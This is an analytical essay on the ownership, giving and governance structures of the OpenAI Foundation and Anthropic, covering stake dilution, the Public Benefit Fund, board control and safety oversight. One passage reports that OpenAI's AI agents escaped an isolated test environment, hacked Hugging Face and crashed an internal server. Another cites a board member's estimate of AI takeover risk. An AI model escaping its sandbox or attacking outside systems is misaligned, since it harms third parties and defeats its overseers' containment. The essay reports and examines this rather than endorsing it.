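The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent little relative to its assets. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. That $1 billion is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be more than $8 billion, but it is not legally a private foundation.

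The timing argument justifies giving the nonprofit some shares early, but it doesn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up its whole residual claim to get them. It could have taken a smaller stake and kept a right to most of the value above, say, $3 trillion. The warrant preserves a little of the upside, but on the estimates above it would add less than ten percentage points to the Foundation's stake even in the best case.

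OpenAI's other argument is that investors and employees wanted ordinary shares. Mowshowitz accepts that future investors might have refused a cap, but replies that OpenAI could have sold them uncapped shares and left the old caps in place. This is a good reply about new investors, because someone who buys 1% of the company gets 1% whether the rest goes to Microsoft or to a charity. It is less convincing about employees, who might have left for a competitor if their shares could no longer gain value.

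Mowshowitz also dismisses the refund threat, and he seems right about the 2024 investors. By October 2025 their claims had nearly tripled in value on paper, so few would have wanted their original money back. OpenAI could probably have repaid them anyway, since it ended the year with more than $20 billion in cash. The $20 billion that SoftBank could withhold was a bigger problem, because it was roughly equal to the year's operating loss.

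Microsoft's veto was probably the hardest obstacle. Mowshowitz concedes that OpenAI may already have put itself in a "stranglehold" and had no choice, but also says past investors gained hundreds of billions of dollars "in exchange for nothing". "Nothing" is too strong for Microsoft, because OpenAI needed its consent and got more freedom to raise money. It is more accurate for the first-round investors and former employees. Their caps disappeared too, although they had no comparable veto and could offer the nonprofit little in return.

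OpenAI says that the nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. It has not published their valuation of the residual claim, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisers gave proper weight to the extreme outcomes, which account for nearly all of the disagreement. The exchange also left the nonprofit in control of the company, which Mowshowitz considers more important than the money if that control lasts.

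### The stake after dilution

OpenAI appears not to have published the Foundation's percentage stake since October 2025, when it gave the figure as 26%. Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* valued the stake at more than $180 billion after the latest funding round.

That round raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so the existing shares were worth $730 billion, or about 86% of the enlarged company. That reduces the Foundation's 26% stake to an estimated 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, used similar arithmetic to estimate that Microsoft's share fell from 27% to about 23%. Both estimates assume that investors pay everything they promised. Amazon made $35 billion of its investment conditional, and without that money the Foundation's stake would be closer to 23%. Issuing new shares to employees would lower the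 stake.

A supposedly leaked ownership table that circulated in 2026 looks more exact but is less reliable. According to The VC Corner, a newsletter, the table lists 2.6 billion shares for the Foundation but is labeled "estimated/reconstructed". It lists SoftBank's stake as 11.75%, while SoftBank's own disclosures put it at about 13%.

The funding round that Deutscher reported in November 2026 was small compared with the company's value, so it would have diluted the Foundation only slightly. A 22% stake in a $1.25 trillion company is worth about $275 billion, more than twice what the Foundation's stake was worth at the closing. To stay at 26% through the March round alone, the Foundation would have had to buy about $32 billion of the new shares.

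## Shares promised to the public as a company grows

The OpenAI Foundation's percentage of OpenAI falls whenever the company issues shares to someone else. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund whose percentage of Anthropic could rise. The fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, and the board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic wrote that technology companies often give their executives escalating stock awards, and that it was directing that equity to the public benefit instead.

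An executive who meets the milestones can usually sue a company that withholds the award, but nobody would have a strong case against Anthropic for withholding the extra 2%, because the board is free to refuse.

### The vote and the baseline

The announcement made the first 5% subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it had already contributed 846,840,960 Class N shares to the fund. That was 5% of its fully diluted shares on June 30, a count that includes shares it may have to issue later, for instance to employees with stock options.

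It is unclear whether stockholders voted. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the S-1 and finds no mention of a vote in the filing. Anthropic was still private at the time, and private companies often get written consent from a few large holders without announcing it. The company is unlikely to have told the SEC that it had contributed the shares if it still needed permission, so by then it probably either had approval or had turned out not to need it.

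The baseline is the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The S-1 left that price blank, but in November Anthropic set it at $83, which puts the first milestone at $124.50, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). For a new issue, the S-1 terms that Token Runner quotes require the shares to have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and to have averaged above it over the ten days before the issue.

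Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above the offer price on December 4, or roughly $120. Even if they passed $124.50 the following week and stayed there, the board could not add the first 2% until spring 2027.

### How large the stake could become

The S-1 sets each milestone 50% above the previous one. The announcement's wording also allowed each step to be read as half of the original baseline, or $41.50. On that reading, Anthropic's shares would pass 198 milestones by the time they reached 100 times the baseline. At 2% each, plus the original 5%, the fund's stake would add up to 401% of the company.

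If the share price is *m* times the baseline, the number of steps *n* is the largest whole number for which 1.5ⁿ is no more than *m*. Five steps need a price 7.6 times the baseline and six need 11.4 times, so a price ten times the baseline gives five steps. The fund's share is then 5% + 5 × 2%, or 15%. At a hundred times the baseline there are eleven steps, and the fund's share is 27%.

Simple addition slightly overstates the result, because each issue of new shares also dilutes the shares the fund already has. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its fund holds five. If the company issues two more to the fund, the fund has seven shares out of 102, which is 6.9% instead of 7%. After *n* steps, the largest stake the fund could have is:

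1 − 0.95 / 1.02ⁿ

| Share price | Multiple of the baseline | Steps | Stake by simple addition | Stake after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| $280 | 3.4 | 3 | 11% | 10.5% |
| $830 | 10 | 5 | 15% | 14.0% |
| $8,300 | 100 | 11 | 27% | 23.6% |

These are upper limits because they assume that the board grants the full 2% every time and that Anthropic never issues shares to anyone else. Anthropic has already issued shares to others. At the offer price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which implies about 18 billion shares. The fund's 847 million shares were roughly 4.7% of that total.

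Issuing shares also delays the steps, because the milestones depend on the share price, as does the trigger of OpenAI's Foundation warrant. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold while its number of shares rose by 50%, the fund would pass four milestones instead of five.

The formula has some advantages over the devices described earlier. Unlike the windfall function, it doesn't require the company to make profits first. The fund could also keep what it received at each milestone even if the share price later fell, whereas the warrant apparently depends on the price on a single date in 2040.

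### A fund that the company owns

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between types of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people (its example was workers whose jobs AI disrupts). This argument is reasonable, since a charity might have trouble justifying payments to a laid-off software engineer with plenty of savings.

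LLCs also face less outside supervision. They have fewer disclosure duties than charitable foundations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make it harder to judge whether the public benefits.

For now, Anthropic's own board decides where the money goes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven members. The directors can donate, transfer or sell the fund's shares. Anthropic has promised to publish the fund's governance rules in the coming months but has not said when the fund will start paying out.

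The board could probably also take the shares back. Anthropic owns the fund, so returning the shares would only move them from one part of the company to another, and the disclosed terms include no promise against it. The future governance rules could prevent this, for example by requiring independent managers' consent. Without such a rule, the public would have to rely on the directors' good faith and their fear of embarrassment. Only stockholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation balances its duties, and they would gain if the shares came back.

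The fund reduces stockholders' ownership of Anthropic only when Anthropic's subsidiary gives the fund's shares away. Suppose investors own all 100 shares of a company, which then issues five new shares to its own subsidiary. The investors still own the whole company, including the subsidiary and its five shares. If the subsidiary gives those shares to a charity, the investors' portion falls to 100 out of 105, or about 95%. Anthropic's accounts reflect this. Token Runner reports that the fund's shares are legally outstanding, but that Anthropic does not count them as outstanding for accounting purposes while its subsidiary holds them.

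Once the shares leave the fund, all the other stockholders bear the cost in proportion to their holdings, including founders, employees and outside investors such as Amazon and Google. The cost of each step is modest compared with the gain that triggers it. If the shares of Tern, the fictional company, rise from $100 to $150, its early investor's stake grows from $20 billion to $30 billion. Giving away another 2% then reduces the stake to about $29.4 billion, so the investor loses about 6% of its gain. The cost adds up over eleven steps, and an investor whose Anthropic shares rose a hundredfold would have made about 124 times its money without the giveaways.

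The fund's Class N shares have no general vote. Anthropic states in its S-1 that they will generally convert to Class A shares, which have a general vote, when they are transferred to an unaffiliated third party. A charity that received shares from the fund could therefore gain voting rights, although the founders' special share would still outvote all the Class A holders combined.

Anthropic also promised in the announcement, but not in the S-1, that the fund's equity would not pay for lobbying or political donations anywhere in the world. The promise doesn't cover the rest of the company, which gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

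### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion, considerably more than the fund has. The promised shares were worth an estimated $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

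Some press accounts, including ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), describe the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth. In the S-1 it is 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", which excludes their other assets. The difference is probably small for anyone whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the founders' pledges in January 2026 by writing that people should worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". But the S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

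The founders can give away the money they pledged without losing their say in the company, which removes one selfish reason to break the promise. Each founder helps decide how the group's special share votes as long as he or she keeps at least 2% of the Class A shares held at the time of the public offering. As Sataua points out, a founder could give away 98% of the stake and keep that role.

Promises of this kind may not be kept. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". A founder could make the pledge binding by transferring the shares to a charity. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, did something similar in 2025, when he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally.

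Anthropic's founders can't yet do the same with most of their shares. They agreed to a post-offering lockup, which bars them from selling or transferring stock for up to a year from November 18, 2026. The lockup could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and they may be able to sell or transfer some shares after about 180 days. What they do with their shares in 2027 and 2028 will be much better evidence than the pledge.

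### Employees' gifts and the company's match

Employees can pledge shares too, and about half of them do. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges, according to plan documents that Canelakes cites. The matching shares are Class N shares. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, at $95 a share.

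Anthropic recorded $541 million of expenses for this matching program in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, described the company's charity expense as a cost to shareholders. The expense is non-cash, and shareholders bear it through dilution. With the match, a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of stock directs $4 million to charity, and the other stockholders bear most of the cost.

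Many employees use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Neither the employee nor Anthropic can take back a gift to such an account, but the law sets no deadline for paying the money out to working charities. Most employees also can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

### What makes up the 20%

When Anthropic announced the fund, it said roughly 20% of its shares would be "dedicated to the public good", counting the founders' and employees' pledges and the company's match. It didn't say how much came from each. The share counts and TechCrunch's estimates give a rough breakdown, as a percentage of the fully diluted shares on June 30.

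| Promise | Approximate share of Anthropic | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's first shares | 5% | Anthropic has issued them, but to a company it controls |
| The founders' pledges | 8% | no |
| Employees' pledges | 1.4% | yes once the shares reach a charity; uncertain before that |
| The company's match | 3.3% | probably, once an employee has met the plan's conditions |
| Further 2% steps | not in the 20% | no |

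The first four rows add up to just under 18%. TechCrunch may have underestimated the employees' part, or the founders may already have given some shares away. Either would help explain why this total differs from Anthropic's figure.

Anthropic or its founders still control about three-quarters of the shares in this reconstruction, so "dedicated" is a generous word for the 20%. Most of it is stock that people say they will give away but could still legally keep. Their stated intentions still have some value, since the founders made their pledge when Anthropic was new and repeated it when the shares were worth around $100 billion. But an estimate of how much money the public could insist on receiving should start with the employees' completed gifts and the matches they have earned, which are worth far less.

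The total also moves with the share price. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at roughly $95 a share. Using the same method, Canelakes put them at about $144 billion four days later, when the shares closed at $87.64.

### OpenAI's offer to the US government

OpenAI has discussed giving shares to the government instead. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described the negotiations in June, when the details were not final. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares. That stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November.

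Under the proposal, the other leading American AI companies would also each give a 5% stake to a single government fund. OpenAI's executives suggested modeling it on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI.

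The payments per person would be small at first. If OpenAI's 5% were worth $62.5 billion and the fund paid out 4% of that annually, each American would receive about $7 a year.

A government fund would put the shares outside the company's control, which Anthropic's subsidiary does not. But if OpenAI issued new shares for the purpose, its other owners would bear the cost. One of the largest is the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with an estimated 22% stake, which would lose about $14 billion of the $62.5 billion.

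The gift would also go to OpenAI's regulator. Shortly before the July reports, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A government that owned part of the company would have a financial reason to allow such launches, which would have given OpenAI an obvious motive for offering the stake. Senator Sanders had called for public ownership of half of each AI company the month before, so 5% may also have looked like a cheap alternative.

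The plan would probably need an act of Congress. In July, The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported no sign of a formal agreement and said it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would take part. No agreement appears to have followed. When EconoTimes compared OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's fund in October, it described only an April policy paper in which OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund without settling how to finance it.

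## The OpenAI Foundation's control over the company

The OpenAI Foundation holds all of OpenAI's Class N shares, which let it choose the company's directors no matter how far new stock dilutes its stake. (Anthropic uses the same name for ordinary shares without a general vote.) OpenAI's Class N shares bring the Foundation no money, but it could cost investors a great deal by using them to hold back a product or refuse a buyer.

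### Choosing directors without owning the company

The Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on its ordinary shares, which are an estimated 22% of the total. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set out the state's conditions for not opposing the restructuring, the Foundation keeps that right as long as it holds Class N shares. If it sold all its ordinary shares for $275 billion, it would still choose every director, but its only claim on OpenAI's future growth would be the warrant. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) warn investors about this possibility in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

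Selling its shares would weaken the Foundation's control of the board in one respect. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but *Not for Private Gain* reports that the company's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If each ordinary share has one vote, the other shareholders need Microsoft's support to outvote the Foundation, because the Foundation holds 22% and Microsoft an estimated 23%. If the Foundation sold its shares to them, they would no longer need Microsoft's support. Even then, they could remove only three directors a year from what appears to be a nine-member board, and the Foundation would name the replacements.

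An advantage of selling all its ordinary shares is that the Foundation would gain much less from a risky but profitable launch, so its directors would have less reason to approve one.

As the holder of the Class N shares, the Foundation must also give written approval before the company can:

- sell itself or its material assets
- change the article of its charter that contains its mission
- change its corporate governance guidelines
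- issue more Class N shares
- create other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

These approvals keep the company from bypassing the Foundation, for example by creating a rival class of voting stock. But the nonprofit had more power before 2025, when it managed the business and could make any decision itself. On most commercial questions, it can now only replace directors whose decisions it dislikes.

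### The safety committee

The Foundation has more direct power over safety. Its board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance it against stockholders' financial interests.

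Outsiders can't tell how far this authority extends, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. The conditions cover both the development and release of models, but the strongest measure they name is halting a release, so the committee may lack the power to stop a training run.

The mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, also leaves directors a lot of discretion. A director who sincerely believes that humanity will do best if OpenAI builds AGI first can vote for a fast release based on the mission alone. The duty stops directors from openly trading safety for profit, but it doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable.

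### Conditions that last and conditions that can change

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained about 20 commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same terms as California's memorandum. The table lists the commitments that most affect control.

| Condition | How it could end or change |
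|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation's board gives up the Class N shares |
| The Foundation must approve a sale of the company and other major steps | The Foundation's board gives up the Class N shares |
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The company amends its charter with the Foundation's approval |
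| The safety committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt releases | The Foundation changes the committee's authority after notifying California |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | The company and the Foundation amend the contract and send California the new terms |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | No end date |
| A second Foundation director stays off the company's board | Due by late October 2026, with no minimum term stated |
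| Independent directors hold a majority on the company's board | No end date, but that board decides who counts as independent |

None of these protections expires on a fixed date. California's memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing, so a future attorney general could release the company from it.

The conditions protect the Foundation better from the company than from its own directors, who could agree to give up most of its powers. The directors must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a serious weakening of the Class N rights. The attorney general can't veto these changes under the memorandum, but would have time to go to court.

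An amendment might not trigger California's 21-day notice if it removed the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues but left the mission and the Class N rights unchanged. Delaware would probably still be notified, because it has a right to advance notice of significant governance changes.

### How control could cost investors money

Suppose Tern, the fictional company, expects a new product to earn $12 billion a year, and a safety committee delays it by two months. If customers wait, Tern loses $2 billion, and the early investor, who holds a 20% stake, bears $400 million of that. If a rival launches first and permanently takes a third of the customers, Tern loses another $4 billion every year. The cost of a safety delay therefore depends heavily on whether competitors are cautious too.

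Refusing a buyer could cost more. If someone offered 30% more than OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation and the Foundation said no, the other shareholders would miss out on about $290 billion and the Foundation on more than $80 billion. Its directors would therefore have a financial reason to accept, as well as a duty to ask whether the sale would serve the mission.

A pause in training would be expensive because OpenAI would still have to pay most of its bills. It spent $34 billion in 2025, or nearly $3 billion a month, much of it on computers and staff that it would presumably keep during a short pause. In a long pause, the company could also lose its position in the market.

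The company agreed to follow the OpenAI Charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. This promise could cost investors the most, but Not for Private Gain notes that it does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

So far the known uses of the Foundation's power have been much milder. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter also said that the company had not resisted. But the dates and reasons are not public, and the committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both formal requests may have come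 under the old structure. The Foundation is not known to have removed a director or refused a sale since October 2025.

OpenAI paused some training and testing in August 2026, when a model called Astra approached the level of hacking ability that the company's rules define as critical. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. It isn't clear whether the safety committee asked for the pause or only heard about it.

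The events before the pause are a reason for doubt. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27 employees had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The committee exists to oversee decisions like these, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about them. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

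The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. Bret Taylor, the Foundation's chair, was asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had employees working on AI safety research. He indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". The committee doesn't need to do its own research, but without staff it depends on the company to tell it when something has gone wrong.

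### The board crisis of November 2023

The old nonprofit board used its full power against the wishes of investors and staff only once. On November 17, 2023, it fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The board acted within its legal powers. Investors had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns, and Microsoft's vetoes did not cover who ran OpenAI. Some investors reportedly considered suing the board, but the terms they had signed would probably have made the case hard to win.

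The employees forced the board to back down without going to court. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and the colleagues who wanted to follow him. If they had left, the directors would still have had undisputed control of the company, but it would have had almost no staff. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and could have continued much of the work itself.

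Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had fired him left. He rejoined the board the following March.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, compare this with events at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its parent, Unilever, had accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Fried thinks OpenAI's board also achieved the opposite of its aim, because Altman stayed while directors and researchers who worried about safety left.

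Two cases are limited evidence, and the OpenAI directors made their own position harder by publicly explaining very little. A board that could point to a specific danger might keep the support of more employees. But the OpenAI episode shows that the right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board much less control when the staff can leave together and a rich partner is ready to employ them.

The restructuring did little to change that, because Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's models and could still offer departing staff a place to continue their work. The directors' legal position is now weaker in one way. When they act for the company on matters other than safety and security, they have to balance stockholders' interests against the mission, and firing an executive for lack of candor might be one of those matters.

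### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Critics argue that the Foundation can hardly supervise the company if the same people run both. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* concludes that the power to hire and fire directors would be "effectively meaningless" if most of those who held it were loyal mainly to the company.

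In that case, the Class N shares would mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Founders often use special voting rights for this purpose. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such rights to defend against Elon Musk's takeover bid.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the Foundation's and the company's boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards have separate duties on each, and California requires them to take annual training in the difference. The company's compliance chief and outside lawyers deliver the training.

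The reply is most convincing for safety decisions, where the rules require directors to consider only the mission whichever board they are sitting on, so in principle they have no divided duty. It is less convincing for a merger, or for a dispute over how many staff the company should lend the Foundation. On those questions the interests of the charity and the stockholders can differ, and nine of the 11 people deciding for the charity also owe duties to the company.

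Some directors also have business interests of their own. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published in October 2026, points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo held stakes. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both companies are significant OpenAI customers. A customer may be reluctant to delay a product it uses, though this doesn't prove that either director would put business first.

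OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring a second director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to fill that role. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

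The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which asks for two directors who are not on the company's board. California's condition instead calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which seems to mean that someone already there in 2025 would leave the company's board. Christiano was new, so OpenAI added a director from outside the company's board without reducing the number who serve on both boards. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the minimum requirement.

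Christiano is willing to disagree with the company in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that in November Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". If a majority of the committee came to agree, its authority over development would be tested much more than by a delayed release. But Christiano has only one of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board and no vote on the company's.

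### What a stock market listing would change

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork to go public, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) described a possible listing in 2027. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of the company's safety and alignment work, calling it an "ill-advised moment", according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026).

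A listing would not in itself cancel the Class N shares, and the company would still need the Foundation's approval to weaken them. Issuing new stock would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake, making it a little easier for other shareholders to remove directors. The Foundation would also have many more potential buyers, so it could gradually sell that stake while keeping control of the board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

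EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, wants the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to the coalition, argue that investors need to know that a charity controls OpenAI and has a duty to put its mission ahead of the share price, and that California's attorney general is investigating the company. They worry about SEC proposals that would require less disclosure from the most valuable new listings.

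Fuller disclosure would help the public and investors, since it could reveal what the safety committee is allowed to do and how many shares the Foundation's warrant covers. It would also make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't warned about a delayed product or a rejected bid.

But investors who understand the Foundation's powers may offer less for the shares. Fried told Gioino that if the structure prevents OpenAI from listing at a reasonable price, "it wouldn't surprise me" if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

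## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not cap investors' returns and has no meaningful claim on the company's profits. It can limit returns only through the directors it elects, who might delay a product or turn down a buyer. If the directors never made such a decision and Anthropic reached a value of $10 trillion, investors would earn as much as they would have without the Trust.

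The trustees gain nothing when Anthropic's value rises, so they avoid one temptation that the OpenAI Foundation faces. They also have no money to give away. Anthropic's planned giving would go through the separate Public Benefit Fund, which the Trust can influence only by choosing directors.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders planned something like the Trust from the start. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that its first investment documents, from 2021, had provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. Between 2021 and 2023, the company developed a sturdier legal structure with outside lawyers, who also looked for loopholes in it.

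The announcement explains why Anthropic thought public benefit corporation (PBC) status was not enough. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but people its technology might hurt usually can't. A PBC's directors may take those people into account, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. The Trust was meant to make a majority of Anthropic's directors answer to someone besides stockholders as well.

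Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can sue a trustee who misuses it. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. The Trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. As Morley and colleagues describe it, the trustees must see that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. The trustees therefore have to balance these aims, and no rule requires them to put safety first. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

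The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. In 2023 the lawyers described the stock's financial claim as very small. By the time of the S-1, the stock had no economic rights.

The trust's five trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then, trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

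Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the Trust before taking certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 reading of the company's charter, these steps included a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, which required five days' notice. Five days is little time to find and elect a new director, so the notice is useful mainly if the Trust already has directors on the board who will listen to it.

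### From one director to a majority

Anthropic had five board seats in 2023. The Trust was to elect one director at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Under the charter, it could elect the third director from May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

The fundraising condition was met first. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives July 2024 as the date the Trust could elect two directors and November 2024 as the date it could elect three, so the board must have determined around March 2024 that Anthropic had raised $6 billion.

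The Trust took much longer to fill a majority of the seats. By February 2026 the board had seven seats, and the charter gave the Trust four of them. Judging by the list of directors in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust got its fourth director on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That was about 17 months after it gained the right to elect a majority.

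The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's seats, resigned in May. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote in which the two groups opposed each other. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. It is unclear whether the tie-breaking rule remained in force after the listing.

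### The charter for the listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to give the seven founders a special class of shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The charter for the November listing has five classes of stock, including the founders' special class.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
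|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | full |
| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires one | full |
| F | the founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | none |
| T | the Trust, which has the only share | elects and removes four of the seven directors | none |
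| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters | none |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three if most of them agree. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one of the three, to a seat Anthropic created in 2023 to represent investors. That director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, was still on the board in October, but the founders can now outvote the investors over who holds her seat.

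New stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%, but a serious disagreement among them could neutralize it. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The other stockholders would then decide the outcome.

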